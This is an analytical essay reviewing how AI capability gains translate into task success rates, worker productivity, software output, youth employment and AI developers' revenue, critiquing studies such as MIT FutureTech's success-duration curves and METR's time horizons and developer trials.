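A success-duration curve shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. If the curve is steep, the model succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones. A small improvement then turns failure into success for the narrow band of tasks in between and changes little else. If the curve is almost flat, the same improvement raises the success rate on every task a little. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) concludes that text-based work follows the second pattern. Its data support a gradual rise in the average success rate, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular worker will see the change coming.

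### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists the tasks that make up American occupations. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the 11,768 tasks, of 18,786, on which a language model could save at least 10% of the working time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

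A typical five-minute task is to write three restaurant bills by hand after the till fails, with a half-price starter split between two of them. One model put $6 on each of those two bills for the starter instead of $3. A four-hour task is to prepare a presentation on the state of a software project, and a week-long task is to create a leadership programme at a manufacturing firm.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers, five per example. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would. Ratings of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and 4 to 6 meant it needed edits. Ratings of 7 or higher meant it was usable without edits, with 7 for minimally sufficient work, 8 for the quality of an average worker and 9 for something better. Of the 60,845 ratings in the final data, 60% were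 7 or higher, 49.7% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9.

To relate success to task length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

chance of success = σ(α + β log₁₀ T)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index, and T is the time a person needs for the task. With T in minutes and a rating of 7 as the bar for success, α is 1.02 and β is −0.27. Making a task ten times longer therefore lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. On this curve, the success rate is 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours).

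The slope varies by occupation. In half of the 22 job families it is clearly negative, between −0.14 and −0.39, and in the others the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Some of those others have few ratings, such as legal work, which has 600 and a slope so uncertain that it could be at least as steep as the average. Healthcare practitioners, with more than 5,000 ratings and a slope of −0.06, are a better example of a truly flat curve. Average success ranges from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the desk work of installation, maintenance and repair.

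Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) lead smaller ones by about 0.47 log-odds on five-minute tasks, but by only half as much on 24-hour tasks. Models released in 2025 lead those from 2023 and 2024 by about 0.36 log-odds at both lengths. Newer models have therefore raised the whole curve almost evenly, which fits the picture of a rising tide.

### One gain on three curves

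Success falls much more steeply with task length on METR's software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to each model separately and finds that the 80% time horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% ones. An 80% success rate is 1.39 log-odds higher than a 50% rate, so these models lost about 1.8 to 2.3 log-odds for each tenfold increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of only 1.08 from the same data, perhaps because they fitted strong and weak models together, which flattens the curve. That slope is still four times as steep as the one in their own study.

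The table shows how the same gain of 1 in log-odds changes three curves. All three start at 50% success on a 100-minute task, so they can be compared.

| Task length | Slope of 0.27 (MIT) | Slope of 1.08 (METR, all models together) | Slope of 2 (METR, single models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 63% → 82% | 90% → 96% | 98% → 99% |
| 10 minutes | 57% → 78% | 75% → 89% | 88% → 95% |
| 100 minutes | 50% → 73% | 50% → 73% | 50% → 73% |
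| 1,000 minutes | 43% → 67% | 25% → 48% | 12% → 27% |
| 10,000 minutes | 37% → 61% | 10% → 24% | 2% → 5% |

On the flattest curve, every task gains between 19 and 25 percentage points. On the steepest, the 100-minute task gains 23 points, while the shortest and longest tasks gain 3 or fewer. An employer who needs help with week-long projects would notice the improvement if the flattest curve applied, but would hardly notice it if the steepest did.

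Still, METR's curve is fairly gradual. With a slope of 2, success falls from 90% to 10% as task length increases by a factor of about 160, for instance from 10 minutes to 26 hours. The word "crashing" fits only if models also improve quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At a slope of 2, that is a gain of about one log-odds a year, so success on tasks of a given length would take a little over four years to rise from 10% to 90%. The critique *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time in METR's newer data at about four months, which would shorten the rise to about two and a half years. The best models in the MIT study gained 0.41 log-odds a year, and at that rate the same rise would take nearly eleven years.

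This also gives a rough value for a step on the capability index. The index frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so a five-point step would correspond to about 0.15 log-odds on the MIT tasks, enough to raise a 60% success rate to 63–64%. The same step corresponds to a gain of 23 percentage points on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark in the middle of its range. The annual rates for the index and the MIT tasks cover only partly overlapping periods, so the 0.15 figure could easily be off by a good deal, but it is very unlikely to be off by enough to close that gap.

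### The same progress in two units

Mertens and colleagues report two speeds for the leading models. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which seems fairly slow. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which would put them among the fastest estimates of AI progress anywhere. Both figures come from one equation, which adds the model's release date R, in years, to the earlier one:

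chance of success = σ(α + β log₁₀ T + δR)

For the leading models, β is −0.308 and δ is 0.411. In the second quarter of 2024, these models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. Each year of progress adds δ to the log-odds of success, so after one year they would succeed on 69% of the same tasks. At that rate, the failure rate takes about 2.4 years to fall from 40% to 20%.

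At a fixed success rate of 60%, the length of task the model can handle grows from 1.5 hours to 32 hours in that one year, doubling every 2.7 months. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.308, so the year's gain of 0.411 offsets about a 22-fold increase. Yet the model's success rate on tasks of any given length rises by no more than about ten percentage points.

A flatter curve mechanically produces a shorter doubling time, because the doubling time in years is 0.30 × |β| / δ, where β is the slope and δ is the annual gain in log-odds. With the same annual gain, a slope of 1.08 would give a doubling time of nine and a half months, and a slope of 2 would give almost a year and a half. If the curve were perfectly level, any improvement would increase the length of feasible tasks without limit. Mertens and colleagues make this point and prefer to measure speed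 by the change in success rates.

The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison, as their results for the three quality bars show.

| Quality bar | Failure rate halves every | Task length doubles every | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88% to 97% |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 2.3 to 3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85% to 96% |
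| Better than average (9) | 3.2 to 4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78% to 91% |

Models are improving fastest at work of superior quality if progress is measured by task length (third column), but slowest at such work if it is measured by failures (second column). The researchers describe progress as faster at the higher quality bars, which is true only for task length. Both measures are correct, but the failure measure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how often she will have to redo the work.

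Time horizons are also hard to use on a curve this flat, because a modest change in the required success rate moves the horizon from minutes to weeks. The curve for all 41 models crosses 50% success at about 100 hours, which would be a surprisingly long horizon for a group that includes small models from 2023. Even the leading models never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes.

METR's data can also give different rates of progress, depending on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes to measure the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the human professionals who tried it. By that measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the curve from which it is derived.

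### What a flat average can hide

METR's repeated attempts suggested that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on single tasks, and the same may be true here. A rise in success from 60% to 69% might mean that 9% of the tasks switched from certain failure to certain success while the rest stayed the same. Someone whose job consists mainly of those tasks would then experience a sudden change, even though the study finds little sign of one.

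The MIT data can't rule this out, because the study did not test each model repeatedly on the same example. The average curve is therefore not enough to support the claim that individual workers are less likely to be blindsided. Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in most job families, which is some evidence that any sudden changes are scattered across the economy rather than concentrated in one field.

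Mertens and colleagues' theory of their curve leaves room for the same doubt. They suppose that a task of length T requires a chain of N₀T^γ steps, and that the number of steps a model can complete before a fatal mistake varies. If the logarithm of that number follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the slope of the success-duration curve is γ/s. They attribute differences in slope between fields to γ, which determines how quickly the number of steps grows with task length. But a large s would flatten the curve just as well. It would mean that models can complete many steps on some tasks but fail early on others of the same length, as we would expect if each task had its own threshold.

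### How far the tasks resemble the work

The average success rate of 60% applies only to tasks that GPT-4 had already judged suitable for a language model. This filter removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks. It may also have affected the slope of the curve, because it excluded long tasks that a language model can't help with.

Every example also had to fit into about 150 words, include all the necessary information and call for a text answer of at most 700 words. For the week-long leadership programme, the prompt supplies the budget, the staff turnover and the limits on time away from work, and the model describes a programme. A specialist would presumably spend much of the week collecting such facts and winning over the people involved, which the test leaves out. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the word limit, if anything, hurt the models on long tasks, which would make the true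 curve even flatter. They note that 84% of the answers were shorter than 600 words. But brevity can also help a model, because a short outline has fewer places for mistakes than the finished product would.

Results on complete projects are much worse. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* reports that AI still fails on more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The survey's percentages are therefore best read as success rates on the written core of a task when someone has already prepared everything around it.

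The measurements are also noisy because workers estimated how long tasks would take. Errors in these estimates flatten the curve by mixing some short and long tasks together. Mertens and colleagues tested whether this could explain the gap with METR by adding random errors to the reported times. They found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27, and they consider errors that large implausible.

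That test probably understates the problem, because the reported times already contained errors before more were added. The middle 80% of reported times run from half an hour to 25 hours. If part of this spread is error, a rough calculation suggests that a typical error of a factor of 2.4 would be enough. But about three quarters of the variation in reported length would then have to be error, which is hard to believe when the tasks range from restaurant bills to week-long projects. A smaller error is plausible, though. METR found that 80% of its own researchers' time estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about two. If the workers' estimates were no better than that, the real slope would be around 0.5.

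Mistaken ratings have a similar effect, because random verdicts pull all success rates towards the middle. When Kwa and colleagues had people score code changes by hand, outside contractors' scores had a correlation of only 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for the code's maintainers. The MIT raters knew their occupation but not the invented workplace, so they may have been somewhere in between. If one verdict in five were wrong, a slope of 1.08 would appear as about 0.65 in the middle of the curve. Adding a typical error of two in the task lengths would lower it to about 0.34, not far from what the study found.

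The one-in-five figure is a guess, and the researchers tried to keep careless answers out by discarding and replacing 43% of the data they first collected. The slope also stayed between −0.17 and −0.25 when they controlled for the worker's background, the occupation and the model. But these controls remove differences between groups and don't correct for noise in the ratings. The curve for office tasks is probably flatter than METR's, but the difference may be much smaller than the published slopes suggest.

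### Is it the work or the scoring?

In the MIT data, computer and mathematical occupations have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average. This contradicts the simplest explanation for the gap, which is that METR tests software work and the MIT study tests everything else. Software tasks can also produce a flat curve on other benchmarks. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real prices. Price should be a reasonable stand-in for hours of work, and the METR researcher who discusses the result says he doesn't know why it occurs.

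Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the slope is steep because METR's tasks include very short ones, some taking only seconds. Excluding the shortest tasks changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99.

They think that the kind of task matters more. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have a definite right answer, and a program checks the result. These tasks also require an agent to take many actions, each of which can go wrong. An office document has many acceptable versions, and the models in the survey wrote it in one go. The hours a person needs to write it may reflect typing, looking things up and arranging material more than a long chain of dependent steps. If so, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a model.

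Scoring is harder to rule out, because the studies that differ in their tasks also differ in how they score them. Strictness alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since raising the required rating from 7 to 9 made the MIT curve slightly flatter. But a stricter rating from the same person still differs from a test that runs the code. A worker who reads a long plan may miss an error that would make it fail in practice, and longer tasks could contain more such errors. To find out whether scoring matters, researchers could score one set of tasks by both methods, for example by asking programmers to rate solutions to METR's tasks from 1 to 9 before seeing the results of the automatic tests.

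METR's slope is also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the curve relies on very few tasks that take one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks and none of the two- to four-hour tasks, a pattern that a smooth logistic curve fits badly. METR's curves are also too shallow, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and the fitting method flattens the whole curve to account for this. When METR counted all tasks under 15 minutes as successes for Claude Opus 4.6, the implied slope rose from about 1.4 to about 2.2. METR also found that one common slope for all models predicted new results better than a separate slope for each. Correcting the known faults would make both groups' curves steeper, but it's unclear how that would affect the gap between them.

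### The projection to 2030

If the trend holds, Mertens and colleagues expect the leading models to complete most tasks of this kind with 88% to 97% success by 2030. The projection has been fairly stable. In April, ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quoted the first version's estimate of 80% to 95% by 2029, and the July equation gives about 84% to 93% for the beginning of that year.

Success would rise from 60% to 69%, 77%, 84%, 89% and 92% over five years, so the annual gain would shrink from nine percentage points to fewer than four. But failures would fall by between a quarter and a third every year, so if a firm pays someone to correct them, that work would shrink about as much, in proportion, in the last years as in the first.

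The forecast lies almost entirely outside the observed data. In the fitted model, most of the tasks start with success rates between 44% and 67%, and many curves that agree in that range could diverge above 90%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows the same problem for time horizons, with four reasonable models that fit METR's results equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with a second type of curve, which is somewhat reassuring, but both versions assume that the yearly gain stays constant. The researchers regard their numbers as an upper bound, because spending on computing power can't keep growing at the past rate and better algorithms may be getting harder to find.

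The models in the study date from August 2025 or earlier, and the top score on the capability index has since risen by about 16 points. The equation implies that the best models of September 2026 would succeed on about 79% of the 1.5-hour tasks. Rating those models would test the trend most directly, and a success rate well above or below 79% would show that the trend had changed.

A success rate of 88% to 97% may also be too low to hand the work over to AI. The critique *Rising Tides* objects to optimistic accounts of the first version and points out that the researchers themselves expected near-perfect performance to take years. The July version suggests 2035 for near-perfect work at the level of an average worker. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Under the July equation, 1.5-hour tasks would reach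 98% in late 2032, more than eight years after they reached 60%, and only at the lowest of the three quality bars.

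## How much do better models raise output and displace workers?

The MIT ratings cover work that models did alone. In most offices, a person uses the model, a firm sells what that person makes, and employment changes only if the firm then wants more or fewer people. A better model could therefore make workers much more productive but change employment only slightly. The evidence on employment is also weaker than the evidence on individual workers, because researchers can randomly assign models to workers but not to whole labour markets.

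### Thirteen models in one experiment

Most trials of AI at work compare people who have a model with people who have none, so they can't show whether a better model helps more. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this by randomly assigning more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no AI on tasks from their own profession. In one task, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on opening a textile factory in Greece, using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

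Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, and each tenfold rise in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) cut it by 6.3%. Both figures are percentages of the remaining time, so each step saves fewer minutes than the last. The table applies the yearly figure to a task that initially takes 25 minutes. The later rows are extrapolations, since the trial covered less than three years of models.

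| Years of progress | Minutes per task | Minutes saved by the latest year | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | | 2.4 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

The tenth year saves less than half as many minutes per task as the first, but it adds about twice as many tasks per hour. The time savings shrink more sharply relative to compute. Increasing compute tenfold cuts the task from 25 minutes to 23.4, and increasing it a hundredfold cuts the task to 21.9.

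Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about ten points a year. Suppose a year of model progress cuts the time a task takes by 8%. A five-point gain, or half a year's progress, would then save about 4%, or one minute on a 25-minute task.

Even that may overstate how much newer models improve on older ones. Merali dated each model by the months between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and its own, and assigned people working without AI to month zero. The fitted line therefore combines the difference between newer and older models with the difference between using any model and using none. If all 13 models saved the same 15% of working time and came out, on average, two years after ChatGPT, the line would still slope downwards by several percent a year.

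The compute estimate avoids this problem because it leaves out the people without AI, but it is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). Given its standard error, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute could be anywhere from about 16% less time to 6% more. Merali's division of progress into 56% compute and 44% better algorithms depends on the same uncertain estimate.

The size of the gain from having any model also depends on the unit of measurement. Base pay per minute was 81% higher with AI, while the average task was about two and a half minutes (9%) shorter, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures can be right because pay per minute gives great weight to the fastest workers. Someone who finishes a $15 task in five minutes earns $3 a minute, five times as much as someone who takes 25 minutes. Presumably a minority of the people with AI finished very quickly.

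The choice matters for Merali's projection that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% in ten years. Merali multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of their cost (57%) and a productivity gain of 175%, which starts from the 81% and adds five years of progress. But the formula, which comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, uses the saving in cost. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time to do the same work, a saving of 64%. Replacing 175% with 64% gives about 7%.

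### Better drafts, the same finished work

Merali also had 11 of the models do the analytical tasks alone, and graders marked the answers on the same scale they used for people. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the unaided grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, regardless of how much compute had gone into the model they used.

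People improved the weaker models' answers, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, but made the strongest models' answers, which scored between 5 and 6, worse. An employer who chose a new model by its unaided scores would have expected a jump in the quality of people's work and seen none. Capability indices are built from this kind of unaided result.

The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference between the two trends is about two and a half times its standard error, but it rests on only 109 unaided answers. Merali concludes that people work towards a fixed standard and stop there. But a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay, so they had a reason to aim higher than 4.35. Perhaps they couldn't tell a very good answer from a fairly good one, or felt they ought to change something. Most of them also came from an online platform for a single session, whereas staff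 who use the same model every day might learn when to leave its draft alone.

The limit on quality does not always hold either. In the earlier version of the trial, with 300 translators, Merali (2024) found that grades for assisted work rose with compute.

The grades also suggest how misleading it can be to place people without AI at month zero. With that placement, quality on the analytical tasks seems to rise by 0.38 points with each year of model release date. Among people who all had a model, quality doesn't rise with compute at all. If the figures for time follow the same pattern, much of the 8% comes from having AI and little from having newer AI.

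Gains also varied with the type of task. On analytical tasks, AI raised total earnings, including the bonus, by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that needed other tools, such as drawing up a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI added $0.34 a minute, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, participants had only a text chat window and had to copy everything between the model and the spreadsheet by hand, whereas current agents can open the file themselves. The gap was therefore partly due to the chat interface, and it may have narrowed since for reasons that have little to do with the models' underlying ability.

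It is also unclear whether the time taken falls at different rates on analytical and tool-using tasks. Merali reports that it fell by 10.7% a year on analytical tasks and 4.8% on tool-using ones, but by about 10.5% and 9.6% after controlling for participants' background.

### Programmers with and without AI

Software developers can use AI inside their own projects, which avoids the problem of working through a chat window. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' estimates of AI's effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

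METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

Over the same year, the 50% time horizon of leading models rose about fivefold, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. At face value, the returning developers' results imply that AI-assisted work took about 31% less time than it would have with early-2025 tools. This comparison is rough because the early-2025 figure covers all 16 developers, and only 10 of them returned.

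METR calls the new data an unreliable signal and believes the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed tasks on which a better model may help most. Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

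*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, estimates a speedup of 5% to 25%, depending on the mix of tasks and developers. It uses assumptions chosen to favour high values, but even the top of that range is far below the speedup many programmers believe they get.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported a 3x speedup. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one version of the value question, respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026.

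A plausible reason that AI increases speed more than value is that people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher with AI may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the gain in value is small because nobody would have spent a week on it. Each new model makes more of these marginal tasks quick enough to be worth doing, so measured speedups grow faster than the usefulness of the work.

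The answers on value may be too high as well. Seven people claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the most enthusiastic users may well have been the most likely to reply. The survey is better evidence of workers' belief that AI has become much more useful in a year than of how much more they produce.

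### From code to finished software

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025.

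Not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave only 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues argue that those methods mistake some of the effect of growing AI use for general changes over time.

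The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests were not simply the same work split into smaller pieces. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only by a factor of 1.7. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022. The estimate for older ones was 12%, which could be due to chance.

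The company also moved much of the checking to machines. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but the load on each reviewer still doubled. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, though this measure would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on developers' use of the tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on the industry average.

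A pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the effect through to public software releases. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers active a year earlier. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines of code, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The total gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

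The next table separates two generations of tools. It gives the change between 21 and 30 weeks after a developer first used each kind.

| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The newer tools tripled the gain in commits and doubled the gain in releases, so better AI raised final output, but by a smaller factor than it raised the amount of code. The gain in releases also varied widely between products. It was 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, and about 1% or less among users of the other two agents. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may attract programmers who are more likely to finish projects.

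Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to bottlenecks in the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. The pattern fits that explanation, but two other factors could contribute. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the first row of the table, and a release can follow the code by months, so some of the gain may not have appeared within 30 weeks. The study also covers only public projects, and most commercial software is private.

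Even a released app has no value until somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, since the middle of 2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

### Did the models improve, or the users?

The two studies disagree about why the effect of AI on coding grew over time. At He and colleagues' company, the gain was about 1.5x after three months of AI use and 2x after nine, and it rose with the amount of AI-written code the developer had accumulated. This looks like learning, but Anthropic also released several new models during those months, and the company's records don't show which developers used which models.

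He et al. tried to isolate the effects of three Claude releases between September 2025 and February 2026 on the company's output. They tested their method on August 2025, which they treated as a month without a launch. August appeared to raise output as much as the three releases did, so they concluded that the method could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. The test was flawed because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both came out that August, according to Demirer et al. But the company's use of AI was also rising steeply around each of the three releases, which is enough to make the two effects hard to separate.

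Demirer and colleagues think that better models, rather than practice, were the main reason the tools' effect on developers' commits grew. They looked at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, so everyone had about the same amount of experience at any given date. The effect on their commits levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. If practice had been the main cause, we would expect a steadier rise. The effect also did not grow in a comparison group of people who started using autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change for months.

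This is the best evidence in either study that a better model raised output among people who were already using AI. Opus 4.5 only equals GPT-5 on the ECI, so the index alone gave no reason to expect a jump at that point, though Opus 4.5 was a larger advance over its own predecessors. However, the evidence covers only one product over a few weeks, and Anthropic could have improved the program around the model at about the same time. Commits are also an early stage of production, where gains are largest.

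### Young workers in exposed jobs

A firm whose programmers become 25% faster can do the same work with 80% of the staff, or 25% more work with the same staff. Higher productivity alone therefore doesn't determine whether employment rises or falls.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

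Since November 2022, employment has fallen by about 11% in the exposed group and grown by about 10% in the comparison group. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19%. About half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the young people in the exposed group lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their summary of the new figures that the change seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little increase in departures.

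The gap was 15% in July 2025, having widened by an average of five to six percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. It widened by four more points over the next eleven months, a slightly slower rate. Meanwhile, the ECI frontier sped up from about ten points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to about 15 since. If the gap followed capability closely, it should have widened faster. But firms may take a year or more to respond, and the researchers have changed how they process the data since the first version, so a difference this small is weak evidence against a close link.

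Other causes could produce the same pattern. Jobs done on a screen are exposed to AI, and are also the easiest to do from home. If firms find it harder to train beginners remotely, they might hire fewer of them regardless of what AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains when they control for remote work and for exposure to higher interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the control for it relies on how suitable an occupation is for remote work, which may not match what firms actually do.

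Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation, because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for it. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. But the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much, or how much a given improvement in the models adds to it.

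### Better models or more users

A small effect on the economy could mean that better models add little, or that few people use them yet. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. That increase alone would raise any effect on the whole economy by about a fifth, even if the models didn't improve. The survey counts firms that use AI, so it doesn't capture large increases in use within those firms, like the one at the company in He and colleagues' paper.

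Suppose that AI makes its users 20% more productive and that they do 20% of all work. Total output is then 4% higher than without AI. The gain in output rises to 5% if a better model makes users 25% more productive, or if use of the old model spreads to 25% of work. Figures for the whole economy look the same in both cases. The employment data have the same weakness, and the two changes are even harder to separate there because more people often start using AI when a new model comes out.

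The experiments with individuals are more informative because they hold adoption fixed. Everyone in Merali's AI groups had a model, so slow adoption can't explain why the trial detected no effect of compute on the time they saved. For short tasks in a chat window, better models probably added little benefit, at least among models up to 2025. But among programmers using agents, commits jumped with Opus 4.5. A better model thus seems more valuable when it can do the work directly than when a person has to rewrite its answer.

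None of these studies measures how a better model changes a firm's finished output when the users, tools and working methods stay the same. A company could measure this by keeping a random group of staff on last year's model for a few months. METR's difficulties suggest that many developers would refuse to give up AI altogether, but they might accept an older model.

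## How do AI revenue and coding speed move with the index?

Trials can show whether a better model helps, but they don't give a formula for converting ECI points into real-world impact. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed two such formulas in its timelines update of August 2026. One links the ECI to the leading AI developer's annualized revenue, and the other to how much AI speeds up that developer's programmers. The group needed them to forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizons, but it is unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

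### Ten times the revenue for every 15 points

According to the AI Futures Project, the leading developer's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI:

revenue after the gain = revenue before × 10^(points gained / 15)

Each point on the index therefore raises revenue by about 17%, five points raise it 2.2-fold, and revenue doubles every 4.5 points. The curve is exponential, so each equal step adds more revenue than the last. The starting amounts in the table are roughly OpenAI's revenue run rates at the end of 2024 and in September 2026, and Anthropic's in October 2026.

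| Revenue before the gain | One point adds | Five points add |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| $50 billion | $8 billion | $58 billion |
| $81 billion | $13 billion | $94 billion |

Revenue's exponential growth with ECI looks less surprising given that the compute needed also grows exponentially. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute. If the compute and revenue estimates are both right, a developer needs ten times the effective compute to gain the 15 points that multiply its revenue by ten.

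### Testing the fit on two companies

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The published figures vary in quality. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its run rate at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News. The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026) cites a more exact figure of $21.4 billion from the news site The Information. Anthropic announced a run rate of $1 billion for the start of 2025, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). For the end of that year it announced about $9 billion, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026).

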